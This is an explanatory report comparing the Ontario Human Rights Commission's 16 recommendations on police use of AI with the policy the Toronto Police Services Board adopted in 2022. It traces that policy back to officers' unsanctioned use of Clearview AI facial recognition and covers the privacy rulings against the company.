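# The Ontario Human Rights Commission's submission on the Toronto police AI policy

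## How Toronto police used Clearview AI and why a policy followed

The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on TPSB Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy*, a letter dated 22 September 2021, made 16 recommendations to Toronto's civilian police board on a draft policy for police use of artificial intelligence (AI). Five months later the board approved what it believed to be the first such policy from any police board in Canada, so readers can compare what the commission asked for with what the board adopted.

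### Who decides and who advises

The Toronto Police Services Board (now the Toronto Police Service Board; here "the Board") consists of elected and appointed civilians. It sets policy for the Toronto Police Service ("the Service"), and the chief of police carries it out and reports back. In *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, a column for the magazine Spacing, Lorinc called this arrangement elegant on paper but "more often honoured in the breach than the observance".

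The Ontario Human Rights Commission ("the Commission") promotes and monitors human rights in the province. Its letter was advice, and the Board was free to ignore any of it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario ("the IPC"), which oversees the province's privacy and access laws, also acted as an adviser on the AI policy.

Ontario's Human Rights Code ("the Code") binds the Board and the Service whether or not they accept the Commission's advice. It prohibits discrimination on listed grounds, including race, disability and age, in areas of life that include public services. Discrimination doesn't have to be intentional. A practice that appears to treat everyone alike can still have an adverse impact on a protected group, as face-matching software would if it made more mistakes with Black people's faces than with white people's. The Commission reads the Code as making an organization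 that uses an AI tool liable for such impacts, even if another company designed the tool or runs the analysis.

### How Clearview reached Toronto

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition software, which compares an image of a face with a database of faces and returns possible matches. Four of Canada's privacy commissioners later described how the product worked in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). The company ran an automated crawler over public web pages, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, and copied the images in which it detected faces, along with each page's title and address. A neural network turned every face into a vector, a set of 512 data points describing its features. When an officer uploaded a photograph, the software computed a vector for that face, compared it with the stored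 ones, and listed the matching images with links to the pages they came from. Clearview told the commissioners that it held no names or home addresses, though a link to someone's social media profile will often supply them.

Clearview's database held more than three billion images, and a person could be in it because somebody, perhaps a relative or an employer, had once put their picture online. Toronto police already had a facial recognition system that searched a far smaller pool of about 1.5 million arrest photographs held by the Service. Only six FBI-trained staff could use it, and the Service had carried out a privacy impact assessment. The Board knew about this system because the chief had reported on it in May 2019. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked the Board for a moratorium on it and called the technology "carding by algorithm", after the police practice of stopping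 people in the street and recording their details.

Toronto police used Clearview AI for more than three months before anyone told the chief. The fullest account is the Toronto Police Service's *Clearview AI* (2020), an internal review submitted on 27 March 2020 by Detective Operations, the branch responsible for specialized investigations. In October 2019, a detective constable from the Child Exploitation Section attended a victim identification meeting in the Netherlands, where the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated Clearview as a way to identify exploited children in online images. The officer tried it there on real Toronto cases, and several moved forward.

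Shortly after the officer's return, Clearview gave the section a free trial. On 29 October the officer told the cyber centre in Intelligence Services about the tool, and by 31 October members of that unit were using it too. Clearview sent an accuracy test, a legal verification, testimonials and pricing options. The Service never bought a licence or signed an agreement.

The first users were specialists in online investigation. On 11 December, the officer presented Clearview at an internal case conference. About 100 people attended, including investigators from Sex Crimes, Homicide and Financial Crimes. The number of Toronto accounts then rose sharply.

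In January 2020 the New York Times reported that hundreds of law enforcement agencies were using Clearview. Global News asked the Toronto police whether they were among them. The Service replied that it used facial recognition software, but wrongly denied using Clearview's. A police spokesperson later explained that the answer was based on information from only some parts of the Service, as Global News reported in *Toronto Police Service confirms some members tested Clearview AI’s controversial facial recognition* (2020). The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because well over 100 officers had opened accounts by early February, and the people answering for the Service in January did not find out that officers were using Clearview.

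Senior command officers learned of Clearview on 4 February, and Chief Mark Saunders learned of it the next day and immediately ordered officers to stop using it. The Service publicly confirmed on 13 February that officers had used the tool. Later that month, it discovered that nine officers had opened Clearview or uploaded images after 5 February. Its reviewers found no wilful disobedience, and officers said they had not known about the order.

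### What the searches produced

Clearview gave the Service a list of 145 accounts, one of them a duplicate. Twenty-nine officers had signed up but did nothing further, and the other 115 ran 2,827 searches. Ninety-three of the 115 worked in Detective Operations and 22 worked in the field. The biggest users in Detective Operations were Sex Crimes (35 officers) and Homicide (26).

Sixty-four of the 115 uploaded images only for testing or training. The remaining 51 used Clearview in 84 criminal investigations, and the Service counted 25 of these as "advanced" through the tool. Officers identified ten victims of child sexual abuse. Two cases had gone to court based at least partly on evidence from the tool.

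The ten victims are the strongest argument for the police's use of Clearview. The figure of 25 investigations calls for more caution because it comes from questionnaires that the working group sent to officers who had used the tool, and an officer's answer that it helped can't show whether police would have achieved the same result without it. In two child exploitation cases, police had already made arrests, and Clearview helped identify the victims so that an investigator could complete the record in an Interpol database. The working group checked that officers had made notes of their searches, which counts in the review's favour, but its members came from Sex Crimes and Intelligence Services, which together accounted for 49 of the 115 users.

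Few records of the searches survived. On 30 January, as press reports circulated, the Child Exploitation Section had asked Clearview to delete Toronto's uploads and results within 24 hours of each search, and the company agreed. Officers had kept screen captures from only two investigations. An outsider would therefore find it hard to tell how often the software returned the wrong person, or whose faces the officers had searched. Clearview described its results in a disclaimer as "indicative and not definitive", and would not send employees to court to explain how the system worked.

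Police use of Clearview AI also spread beyond its original purpose of finding exploited children. Officers ran 31% of their searches to identify suspects and 20% to identify victims, and they used the tool in fraud, drug and break-and-enter cases. The Service estimated that only about 54% of searches had an investigative purpose, which leaves some 1,300 without one. The reviewers nonetheless concluded that the risk to criminal investigations had so far been low.

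### The legal objection

On 2 February 2021, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the findings of their investigation into Clearview, which did not cover the company's police users. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, and argued that it didn't need to because the pictures were already public. The commissioners found that the legal exception for "publicly available" information did not cover images taken from social media and used for an unrelated purpose. They also found that consent would not have made the business acceptable, because its purpose was inappropriate. They said Clearview used the pictures for something unrelated to the reasons people had posted them, often to the detriment of the people shown, and exposed a great many people who would never have anything to do with a crime to serious harm.

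Clearview answered that any harm was hypothetical and no worse than a Google search of someone's name, and it pointed to murders and child exploitation cases that its software had helped to solve. Toronto's ten victims support that argument, and the case for using the tool to search for an abused child is very strong. But the commissioners were judging the database, which Clearview could build only by indiscriminately collecting images of people's faces, and a successful search does not change how the company got them.

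Courts have mostly backed the commissioners since. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered Clearview to stay out of the province's market and to make best efforts to stop collecting images of residents' faces and delete those it held. A judge upheld the order in December 2024, as did the Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Iyer (2026), writing for all three judges, held that provincial law still applied after Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020 because the company kept collecting images of the faces of people in the province. In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. The court's public docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision as of early June.

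In Alberta, the Court of King's Bench upheld a similar order in 2025 but accepted part of Clearview's constitutional argument. It found that the province's definition of "publicly available" excluded nearly all internet content and so restricted freedom of expression without justification. Canadian Lawyer reported that the court struck out the words that tied "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers, which brings unprotected online material within the exception. Torys' *Clearview in the Alberta courts* (2025) nevertheless advised readers that mass scraping for facial recognition was still not permitted. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the Court of Appeal scheduled the next hearing for 9 October 2026. In Quebec, Clearview's challenge had produced a ruling on confidentiality but none on the merits when the Ontario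 Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* surveyed the cases. The argument that the pictures were already public is somewhat stronger in Alberta than it was in 2021, but it has not yet won Clearview a case.

These rulings concern a company. The closest thing to a ruling on police conduct is the federal commissioner's finding that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, broke the Privacy Act by running hundreds of searches of an illegally compiled database, according to Digital Watch. Toronto's police are subject to Ontario's privacy law instead. Brian Beamish, the IPC at the time, told Global News that his office questioned "whether there are any circumstances where it would be acceptable to use Clearview AI".

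The four commissioners also noted credible doubts about the accuracy of facial recognition but made no finding on them. Privacy law alone would not fill that gap, because software trained on lawfully obtained photographs can still misidentify some groups more than others, and police can still use it on some communities more than others. The Commission took up these questions, which fall under the Code.

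### From the stop order to the policy

Lorinc traced the Toronto Police Services Board's policy directly to public outrage over Clearview. On the web page for its public consultation, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, the Board explained why it wanted a policy without naming the company. But its example of a technology too risky to allow was facial recognition software "with illegally-sourced data that could result in mass surveillance", which very likely refers to Clearview.

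- **6 March 2020.** The chief's office issued an order prohibiting any use of AI, Clearview included, except for processes that the Board and the Service had already approved. The Professional Standards Unit was to investigate every breach.
- **By September 2021.** Board staff, working with the Service's chief information officer, had an early draft of a policy. They consulted the Commission, the IPC, the Law Commission of Ontario, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and academics.
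- **22 September 2021.** The Commission sent its letter.
- **8 November 2021.** This is the date on the consultation draft, which the Board published for comment. More than 40 submissions came in, one of them from Clearview AI.
- **20 December 2021.** The IPC commented on the published text, in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *The Toronto Police Services Board’s Public Consultation* (2021).
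- **28 February 2022.** The Board approved the policy.

The Commission was commenting on an earlier draft than the one the public saw. The published version is dated nearly seven weeks after the Commission's letter, and the Board said it reflected the advice received up to that point. Where the published text agrees with the Commission, the Board may have changed it in response to the letter, or the wording may already have been in the draft. The Board's staff were evidently sorting AI tools by risk before the Commission wrote, because the letter already refers to extreme, high, moderate and low risk technologies.

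## What the Commission recommended in September 2021

Patricia DeGuire, the Commission's chief commissioner, signed the six-page letter, which the Board posted as *Consultation on the Toronto Police Service Board’s Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2021). The recommendations follow a short argument about discrimination. Much of the argument's wording comes from the Commission's earlier *Policy on eliminating racial profiling in law enforcement*, which explains the reasoning in more detail.

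### How a risk score repeats old stops

The Commission gives the example of a tool that rates people's risk by counting how often officers have stopped them, which makes them "known to police". If racial profiling leads officers to stop Black or Indigenous people more often, those people build up longer records, and the tool gives them higher risk ratings. A high rating then gives officers a reason to stop the same person again.

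In the profiling policy, the Commission described a police department that ranked people on a points system, with one point for every police contact. If officers stopped one man six times in a year and another man once, and neither had committed a crime, the men would score six and one. The department would treat the score of six as grounds for more contact, so the gap would probably be wider a year later.

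Even if every entry in those records is correct, the number of stops measures police attention quite well but not the man's behaviour. Leaving race out of the data doesn't fix this, because the number of stops correlates with race, as do other inputs on the Commission's list, such as a "gang associate" label or a social tie to someone who died in a shooting.

Predictions about places can go wrong in the same way. The Commission cited a study of a city where drug use was fairly even across neighbourhoods, according to public health data. The researchers ran a well-known predictive algorithm on police records of drug offences, and the hotspots it produced followed past police targeting of racial minorities instead of drug use.

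The argument is strongest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession. Most burglaries are recorded because a householder calls, so extra patrols should distort burglary figures less, although police still decide which reports count as crimes. The Commission gave no figures for any Toronto tool. It also said very little about how facial recognition discriminates, beyond pointing to the concerns in its profiling policy.

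### Why the police answer for someone else's software

The Commission's view that police are liable for a tool's discriminatory effects, no matter who built it, is based on general rules in the profiling policy. Section 46.3 of the Code makes an organization responsible for what its employees and agents do in the course of their work. The Commission compares a police board to a company's board of directors and considers that the police board can be liable for discrimination by officers.

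A software company may not be an employee or agent of the police, but the claim doesn't seem to depend on that. The police provide the service, and an officer makes the stop or arrest. The effect on the person stopped or arrested is the same whoever wrote the program.

The Commission also considers it unacceptable for an organization to choose to remain unaware of possible violations. On that view, police who buy a tool without asking how it performs on different groups are not excused by their ignorance or by a vendor's refusal to answer. This is the Commission's reading of the Code, and a tribunal or court would have to decide an actual case. That reading explains why so many of the 16 recommendations are about finding out what a tool does.

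### Consultation and human rights principles (1 to 3)

In Recommendation 1, the Commission called for a commitment to "meaningful consultations" while the Board developed and applied the policy. It wanted the Board to hear from the public, representatives of groups that the Code protects, and experts in human rights, privacy law, criminal law, data science and legal aid. Recommendation 2 would require the same consultations for each AI technology that might harm people or affect their rights. The Commission repeated this condition about harm and rights, with small changes, throughout its proposals on risk.

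In recommendation 3, the Commission said the policy should recognize human rights principles, commit to addressing systemic bias, and acknowledge that AI can facilitate discrimination both against individuals and across whole systems. Such a statement requires little of a board compared with recommendation 2, under which police would have to consult a wide range of people before using a tool.

### Definitions and risk categories (4 to 8)

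The Law Commission of Ontario (2021), the province's law reform agency, commented on the same unpublished draft on the same day. That draft had four risk categories, from extreme to low, and contained nothing on how to mitigate harm at each level. The Human Rights Commission proposed to fill in the categories:

- **4.** Define technical terms such as "artificial intelligence", "automated decision-making" and "data" in plain language, and also ordinary words such as "public", "decision" and "bias".
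- **5.** Define each risk level in plain language, with current examples and the mitigation measures it requires.
- **6.** Treat as Extreme Risk, and so ban, any system known to carry bias that can cause harm or affect someone's rights despite mitigation.
- **7.** Treat as Extreme Risk, and so ban, any system that is not fully explainable.
- **8.** Treat as High Risk any system that would significantly change operations or the allocation of resources in a potentially harmful way.

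Under the Toronto Police Services Board's consultation draft, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2021), police could not use Extreme Risk tools, would need the Board's approval for High and Moderate Risk tools, and would only have to inform the Board about Low Risk ones. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario complained in December 2021 that the draft still illustrated its risk levels with a mixture of data flaws, applications and harms instead of defining them. It wanted the levels to be based on how severe and how likely each kind of harm was.

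Recommendation 6 applies to a biased tool only if the bias is known and the potential for harm remains after attempts to mitigate it. The word "known" is its weak point, because police who never test a tool will not know whether it is biased. Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021), in *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board’s Use of New Artificial Intelligence*, raised this objection to similar wording in the consultation draft. They wrote with the support of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a gender equality charity, and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They wanted the Board to classify tools by their potential for harm, and to treat a lack of independent validation as a high or extreme risk in itself. That rule is better for new software, because there may be no evidence yet on whether it is biased. The Commission relied on the yearly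 audits in recommendation 15 to reveal bias.

Recommendation 8 would cover software used to direct police patrols. Such tools can cause harm without using anyone's personal information. The IPC pointed out that a gunshot detector can bring more officers into a neighbourhood without identifying any residents. The consultation draft rated tools that suggest how to allocate resources as only Moderate Risk, but the Toronto Police Services Board's consultation web page gave a system for deploying units "to maximize crime suppression" as its High Risk example.

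The draft required Board approval and a year of monitoring at both levels, so the disagreement mattered less than it may seem. A High Risk rating added a public consultation after deployment. Thomasen and colleagues went much further and proposed banning tools that use historic police data to direct more officers to an area. They argued that even an accurate tool can repeat the over-policing of particular neighbourhoods. The Commission's own account of biased records supports this argument, so it is a little surprising that the Commission settled for High Risk. A score that counts past stops could still fall under the ban in recommendation 6 if police knew of its bias and could not prevent the harm.

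### The ban on tools that nobody can fully explain

Recommendation 7 is the most far-reaching of the 16. The Commission wanted the Board to ban "any AI system that cannot be fully explainable in its behaviour", but did not define "fully explainable".

A person arrested on a program's suggestion needs an explanation to contest it, and the IPC noted that even the developers of a complex model can have difficulty describing how it reached a decision. But read literally, recommendation 7 would also ban speech-to-text software. This software typically uses a neural network, which converts sound into words through millions of numerical weights, and no engineer can fully explain why it chose one word over another. The Board's web page gave the transcription of body-worn camera audio as its example of a Low Risk tool. The recommendation would also ban a translation engine for the police website,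 which was the Board's example of Minimal Risk.

The letter's next sentence may narrow the ban. The Commission wrote there that the assessment of Extreme Risk should include a system's ability to cause potential harm or affect an individual's rights. If the ban requires potential harm, police could keep the translation engine, but if harm is only another factor to assess, the ban still covers every unexplainable tool.

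The Commission probably meant to ban only unexplainable tools that could hurt someone, although the word "any" suggests a ban on all of them. It tied recommendations 2, 6 and 8 to potential harm too. It also asked for a definition of Low Risk technologies, and a blanket ban would exclude most modern software from that category.

Thomasen and colleagues objected to the Board's use of transcription software as a Low Risk example because these programs can misquote people who speak vernacular English, particularly in racially marginalized communities, and so damage the evidence about their encounters with police. But a defence lawyer can play the recording and correct the transcript without understanding neural networks. Nobody can check a score for how likely a person is to commit a crime in that way. Whether a human can check the output seems a better dividing line here than whether anyone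 can explain the system.

Recommendation 7 would appear to ban facial recognition even on the narrow reading, because facial recognition also relies on neural networks and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Yet in recommendation 16 the Commission advised "extreme caution" with facial recognition, which would make little sense if the tool were banned. The two recommendations are consistent only if "fully explainable" requires less than it appears to. Draft Canadian guidance that the IPC cited offers one such meaning, in which police would test the software to find its rates of false positives and false negatives but would not need a comprehensive explanation of how it identified a particular person.

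The IPC rejected an automatic ban. It proposed that police, when assessing a tool's potential harms, treat a lack of explainability as an aggravating factor and good explainability as a mitigating one. Every tool, including low-risk ones, would also have to meet a baseline for explainability, partly because police must be able to answer freedom of information requests about any of them. The IPC directed its criticism at the consultation draft, which it described as rating unexplainable tools Extreme. But the draft rated them High, so the criticism applies much better to the Commission's letter.

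The IPC's approach works for transcription software and is the more workable of the two, but its weakness is the discretion it leaves to assessors. The IPC acknowledged that there was not yet a clear standard for a meaningful explanation, and an assessor who wants a particular tool could decide that its opacity is only a minor aggravating factor. Thomasen and colleagues proposed a firmer rule for commercial products that could affect individual rights. Police may not use such a product if the company cannot supply the source code, training data or other information needed to explain the system. Police can apply this rule by asking the vendor for that information. However, the rule addresses secrecy, and a company could hand over everything it has and still be unable to explain why its network matched two faces.

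The Commission has since adopted a more flexible standard. In January 2026, it and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario jointly issued *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The principles still require explainability but no longer include the word "fully". An institution must be able to describe how and why a system produced its outputs, at a level of detail that varies with the audience.

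### Tools already in use (9)

Recommendation 9 would apply the policy retroactively. The Service would have to seek the Board's approval for any existing technology that the Board had not approved under the new policy, test it, and monitor the outcomes. Since the policy did not yet exist, the requirement covered all existing technology, including the search of arrest photographs that the chief had reported to the Board in 2019.

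The IPC made a similar request in December, reasoning that a tool gets a risk rating only if somebody assesses it. It also asked the Board to cover free trials by individual officers, which is how officers had started using Clearview AI. Thomasen and colleagues asked the Board to include specific products, among them the Service's facial recognition system and IBM's statistical software.

### Publication and data (10 to 13)

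- **10.** Publish all documents related to any AI technology considered under the policy, including the risk assessments, in plain language where possible.
- **11.** Keep a public catalogue of the AI systems in use, explaining what each is for, when police use it, what happens to the information, and what they do to minimize discriminatory effects.
- **12.** Collect and publish data on the use of AI, broken down by Code-protected and other social groups.
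- **13.** Set performance indicators that show whether a tool introduces or perpetuates bias, and whether it achieves its operational goal.

Recommendation 10 has no exception for confidential material, but other advisers were more cautious about disclosure. The Law Commission of Ontario accepted that police may have legitimate operational reasons to keep parts of a system confidential. The IPC wanted police to publish their impact assessments, subject to the exemptions in access law, or at least summaries of them.

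The data in recommendation 12 would be the best test of the Commission's argument about biased records. If police published the race of the people a tool flagged, outsiders could see whether it kept flagging people from the same groups. Without such figures, the bias indicators in recommendation 13 would have little to measure. But police would have to record more personal characteristics of the people they deal with, and the letter contains no detail on how to do that safely.

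### Complaints, oversight and provincial law (14 to 16)

In Recommendation 14, the Commission called for a public process to hear, adjudicate and remedy complaints about the consequences of AI, with a right of appeal. The IPC also proposed a channel for officers to report violations to the Board anonymously.

Under recommendation 15, an independent body would audit all existing AI systems for bias every 12 months, report on systemic problems, and hold yearly public reviews of the policy. The copy on the Ontario Human Rights Commission's website specifies that the audits include "low risk" applications. The copy the Board posted omits this detail, though "all" would cover them anyway. The consultation draft left reviews to the chief, at least once every five years. The Law Commission of Ontario also thought self-governance was insufficient for systems that affect individual rights. The Human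 Rights Commission did not say which body should do the work or who would pay for it.

In recommendation 16, the Commission urged the Board to press the province for legislation on AI in policing. It also advised the Board and the police to exercise "extreme caution" in anything further they did with AI until such a law was in force, especially in high-risk uses such as facial recognition and predictive policing.

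The Commission asked for nothing else on facial recognition specifically. It did not ask Toronto to adopt a ban or moratorium, though its letter opens with examples of stronger measures elsewhere. These include California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body-worn cameras and broader municipal bans in Oakland, San Francisco and Somerville. The Commission also quoted the United Nations human rights chief's call for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, which was not specific to facial recognition.

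Thomasen and colleagues asked for an immediate moratorium on algorithmic policing tools that do not meet three conditions: independent evidence shows that the tool is reliable, police need it for the task, and its benefits are proportionate to its costs and harms. Quoting a 2020 Citizen Lab report, they said the moratorium should begin with facial recognition. They also warned against using the protection of women and children to win support for wider police powers, and against assuming that approval for one purpose justifies another. Clearview's spread from child exploitation cases to fraud and break-ins is a fair example of what worried them.

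Under a moratorium, the police must stop using a tool until they can show that it passes a test. "Extreme caution" requires no test, so the Service could have kept searching its arrest photographs while claiming to exercise it.

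## What the Board adopted in February 2022

The Toronto Police Services Board's policy consists mostly of instructions to the chief, who must write procedures for assessing new AI tools. The Board set the minimum those procedures must contain. Its definition of "new" also covers an existing tool if the Service adds AI to it, gives it substantially different data, or uses it for a purpose that substantially changes the data it collects or uses.

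The text now on the Board's website includes amendments from January 2024. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024* (2024) describes a staff proposal to narrow the definition of AI but does not mention changing the risk categories, so the categories are very probably the ones the Board approved in 2022. Lorinc's column from March 2022 confirms several of the bans.

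### The five risk categories

The rating a tool receives decides almost everything that happens to it afterwards.

- Extreme Risk: the Service may not buy or use the tool. Examples are tools whose output no qualified person checks, tools for mass surveillance, tools that could slow an officer's reactions when lives are at stake, and tools with data from an illegal or unknown source.
- High Risk: the chief needs the Board's approval first. The category includes facial recognition, tools that help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, and tools with poor or biased data.
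- Moderate Risk: the chief again needs approval. These are tools whose mistakes a human checker may have trouble spotting, and tools trained on the Service's existing data.
- Low Risk: the chief informs the Board and explains the rating. These tools help with administrative decisions about members of the public.
- Minimal Risk: everything else. The chief doesn't have to report these tools or list them publicly.

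To get approval, the chief must submit a report explaining why the Service needs the tool, where its training data came from, and how it might affect groups that the Code protects. The report must also cover the vendor's record on data security and ethics, feedback from consultations, and a plan for auditing the tool's use. The Board can then approve the tool, allow a pilot, ask for more analysis or seek an independent review.

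After full deployment, the chief monitors a Moderate Risk tool for 12 months and a High Risk tool for 24. High Risk tools also require a public consultation after deployment, a second report to the Board, and a review at least every two years. The Toronto Police Services Board's consultation draft had set the same monitoring period and review schedule for both risk levels.

The weak point is that the chief, who wants the tool, also rates its risk. A member of the public who suspects that a rating is too low can tell the Board's executive director, who must report the concern to the Board if the concern is probably right. But Minimal Risk tools don't appear on the public list, so outsiders are unlikely to know about the ratings they might challenge.

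A change of wording may have enlarged the Minimal Risk category. In the draft, Low Risk covered tools that help officers make "decisions" about members of the public, but in the final policy it covers only "administrative decisions". Read literally, the final policy assigns a tool to Minimal Risk if it helps with an operational decision and meets none of the listed High or Moderate criteria, and the Board never hears of it. The Board is very unlikely to have intended this. Because the High and Moderate lists are open-ended, a careful assessor could still place the tool in one of those categories, but a careless one might not.

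### How the policy treats faces and predictions

Clearview AI falls under Extreme Risk on at least two grounds. First, the ban applies if anyone knows or thinks that the data was illegally sourced, and four privacy commissioners had already found that Clearview's was. Second, the ban covers mass surveillance. The draft defined this as "indiscriminate covert monitoring" of a population, so Clearview could have argued that it searches for one face at a time and monitors nobody. The final definition also includes analysis of indiscriminately collected data on a population or a significant part of one, which describes Clearview's database well.

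Having two grounds matters because Clearview is still challenging the finding of illegality in court. If Clearview won, the first ban would be much weaker in Toronto, but the second doesn't depend on whether the collection was legal.

The policy also covers tools acquired the way Clearview was. The chief must assess a tool before acquiring it, even if it is free, and officers may not use it until they have approval and training. A free trial that a detective started on their own initiative would break both rules.

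The Board classed facial recognition with lawfully obtained photographs as High Risk, so the Service can use it with approval. Dubi Kanengisser, one of the two staff members who presented the policy to the Board, defended this approach before a parliamentary committee in 2022. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, any tool that uses facial recognition or other biometrics (measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify someone) would need considerable advance review and at least two years of follow-up. That fits the aim stated on the Board's consultation page, to let police "reap the benefits" of AI while keeping its risks down. How well review protects people compared with a ban depends on how closely the Board examines what the chief submits.

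A tool that recommends where to send patrols is also High Risk, because the category includes any process that suggests "an allocation of policing resources". The draft had rated such tools Moderate. The new wording is broad enough to cover the Board's own example of a Medium Risk tool, a traffic analysis system that recommends where to deploy officers. Here the Board went further than the Commission, which had asked for a High rating only for changes that were significant and could cause harm.

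The Board treated predictions about people much more strictly. Its policy bans, as Extreme Risk, any score for how likely someone is to reoffend and any tool that predicts whether an individual or a group will offend. The ban applies even if the score is accurate, a vendor can explain it, or an officer checks every result. The draft contained no such ban, and the Commission hadn't asked for one in those terms.

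Predictions about places may be hard to separate from predictions about people. Software that forecasts burglaries on a particular block would normally count as High Risk because it makes no prediction about a named person. But if the block is small enough, its residents could fairly say that police are predicting the behaviour of a group.

The adopted policy also bans AI tools that use records of street checks, or carding, which the draft did not. Any tool that uses information collected under the Board's policy on these stops, or the older contact records defined in that policy, is Extreme Risk. This covers the Commission's example of a risk score built on past stops. But arrest records can reflect the same patterns of police attention, and a tool trained on them may be only Moderate Risk if nobody at the Service thinks the data is biased.

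### The policy compared with the 16 recommendations

The final policy meets six of the recommendations at least in substance, partly meets six others, and doesn't meet four. The section numbers below follow the policy's cross-references.

| No. | What the Commission recommended | Result | Where the policy shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consult widely on the policy itself | Partly met | Section 1 requires consultation on the chief's procedures; section 22, on reviewing the policy, requires none |
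| 2 | Consult on each potentially harmful tool | Met | Section 7(i): feedback from experts, affected communities and the public |
| 3 | Recognize human rights principles and systemic bias | Met | Guiding principles |
| 4 | Define terms in plain language | Partly met | Definitions of "bias" and "data", but none of "decision" or "public" |
| 5 | Define each risk level, with examples and mitigation | Partly met | Section 1(c) lists criteria; section 1(e) leaves mitigation to the chief's procedures |
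| 6 | Ban tools with known, harmful bias | Met | Section 1(c), Extreme Risk |
| 7 | Ban tools that are not fully explainable | Not met | Section 1(c) makes them High Risk |
| 8 | Rate harmful changes in operations or resources High Risk | Met | Section 1(c), High Risk, for resources |
| 9 | Apply the policy to existing tools | Met | Sections 16, 18 and 19 |
| 10 | Publish all documents | Partly met | Sections 2, 15 and 17, with an exception for confidential information |
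| 11 | Keep a public catalogue | Partly met | Section 17, with little detail on Low Risk tools |
| 12 | Publish data broken down by Code-protected group | Not met | No such duty |
| 13 | Track bias and operational results | Met | Section 7(p): indicators for goals and "unintended consequences" |
| 14 | Create a complaints process with appeals | Partly met | Section 13: a way to submit concerns |
| 15 | Have an independent body audit every tool yearly | Not met | Sections 20 to 22 leave reviews to the chief and the Board |
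| 16 | Press for provincial law and use extreme caution until then | Not met | The preamble notes the legal gap, with no commitment to lobby |

A statement of principle and a ban count equally, so the total is only a rough guide. The last row is also a little unfair to the Board, which could press the province for a law without writing that into a policy for the chief.

On recommendation 6, the Board's wording is stronger than the Commission's. The ban also covers tools that are "likely" to cause harm through bias or other flaws despite mitigation, so police can't avoid it by leaving a tool untested. But the chief is again the one who judges what is likely.

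The Board sensibly refused to ban unexplainable tools, since a ban would have covered a lot of ordinary software. But it kept the phrase "fully explainable" and classed tools that fail this test as High Risk instead. It also defined the phrase to mean that users must be able to understand a result, why the machine reached it, and how a different input would have changed it. Taken literally, that definition makes speech-to-text software High Risk, although the Board had given it as an example of Low Risk.

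The final policy sets much stricter rules for existing tools than the draft did. The draft required the chief to report any High or Moderate Risk tool already in use and plan to seek approval for it, but let the Service keep using it in the meantime. The final policy requires a plan to pause the tool within three months. If an existing tool is found to be Extreme Risk, the Service must stop using it immediately and assess the harm it may have done, including to criminal cases. But the chief had until December 2024 to finish identifying and assessing existing tools, so a risky one could have stayed in use for nearly three years before anyone rated it.

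Recommendations 12 and 13 belong together, but the Board adopted only Recommendation 13. Before approval, the chief must analyse whether a tool could disproportionately affect groups that the Code protects, but this analysis only predicts the tool's effects. Afterwards the chief tracks "unintended consequences", which could include bias, but does not have to publish figures by race or any other protected ground. A patrol tool could meet its target for response times while sending more and more officers to the same Black neighbourhood, and the published indicators might not show it.

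The public list has a similar gap, because readers can't use it to judge whether a Low Risk tool deserves that rating. For High and Moderate Risk tools, the Service must publish the purpose, the information collected, the circumstances of use and the chief's reports to the Board. For Low Risk tools, it only has to publish the name, the maker and a brief description such as "speech-to-text".

People can report concerns through the Toronto Police Services Board's web form, *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service*. The executive director gives the Board a summary and directs anyone with a formal complaint to the existing police complaints system. A man who believes that officers questioned him because of a false face match, for example, can use the form to report his concern about the software, but nobody has to rule on it or offer him a remedy, and there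 is no appeal.

The biggest gap concerns recommendation 15. A tool could be proposed, used and retired without any independent review. The Board can choose to seek one when the chief proposes a tool. Once the tool is in use, the chief reviews it every two years if it is High Risk and every five if it is Moderate. For Low Risk tools, the five-yearly review only checks that the use and the risk haven't changed. The Board did commit to reviewing the whole policy at least every three years, which was not in the draft.

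### How much came from the Commission

A match in the table doesn't prove that the Commission caused it. Others asked for some of the same things during the public consultation. For example, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and Thomasen and colleagues made similar requests about tools already in use. The police service's own Equity, Inclusion & Human Rights Unit also commented, calling the draft policy "a crucial first step" in a December 2021 letter (Toronto Police Service, 2021).

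The Commission may also have influenced the policy before the public draft appeared. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) understood that the Board had already worked early feedback from the Commission and the Law Commission of Ontario into that draft. The Commission's letter and the draft do share some distinctive wording, including the awkward phrase "cannot be fully explainable in its behaviour" and almost the same list of vulnerable groups.

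One side evidently copied the phrases from the other, but it is unclear which. The Board may have taken them from the Commission's letter, or the Commission may have been quoting the earlier draft, which the Law Commission of Ontario commented on that same day, and asking the Board to move unexplainable tools up a level.

The change to resource allocation is easier to trace. The Commission asked for a High rating in September 2021, but the November draft still rated it Moderate, and the February policy rated it High. If the letter alone had persuaded the Board, the change would probably have appeared in November. The public consultation seems a more likely cause, though the Commission's earlier request may have contributed. The bans on predicting offending and on using street-check records were also added after November, and neither directly matches anything in the letter.

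### What experts made of it

Lorinc interviewed three specialists shortly after the vote. Teresa Scassa, a privacy law expert at the University of Ottawa, called the policy "a very genuine effort" and was most struck that the Board had done it at all. Her praise is fair, since the Board had few examples to follow, but it applies more to the attempt than to the rules.

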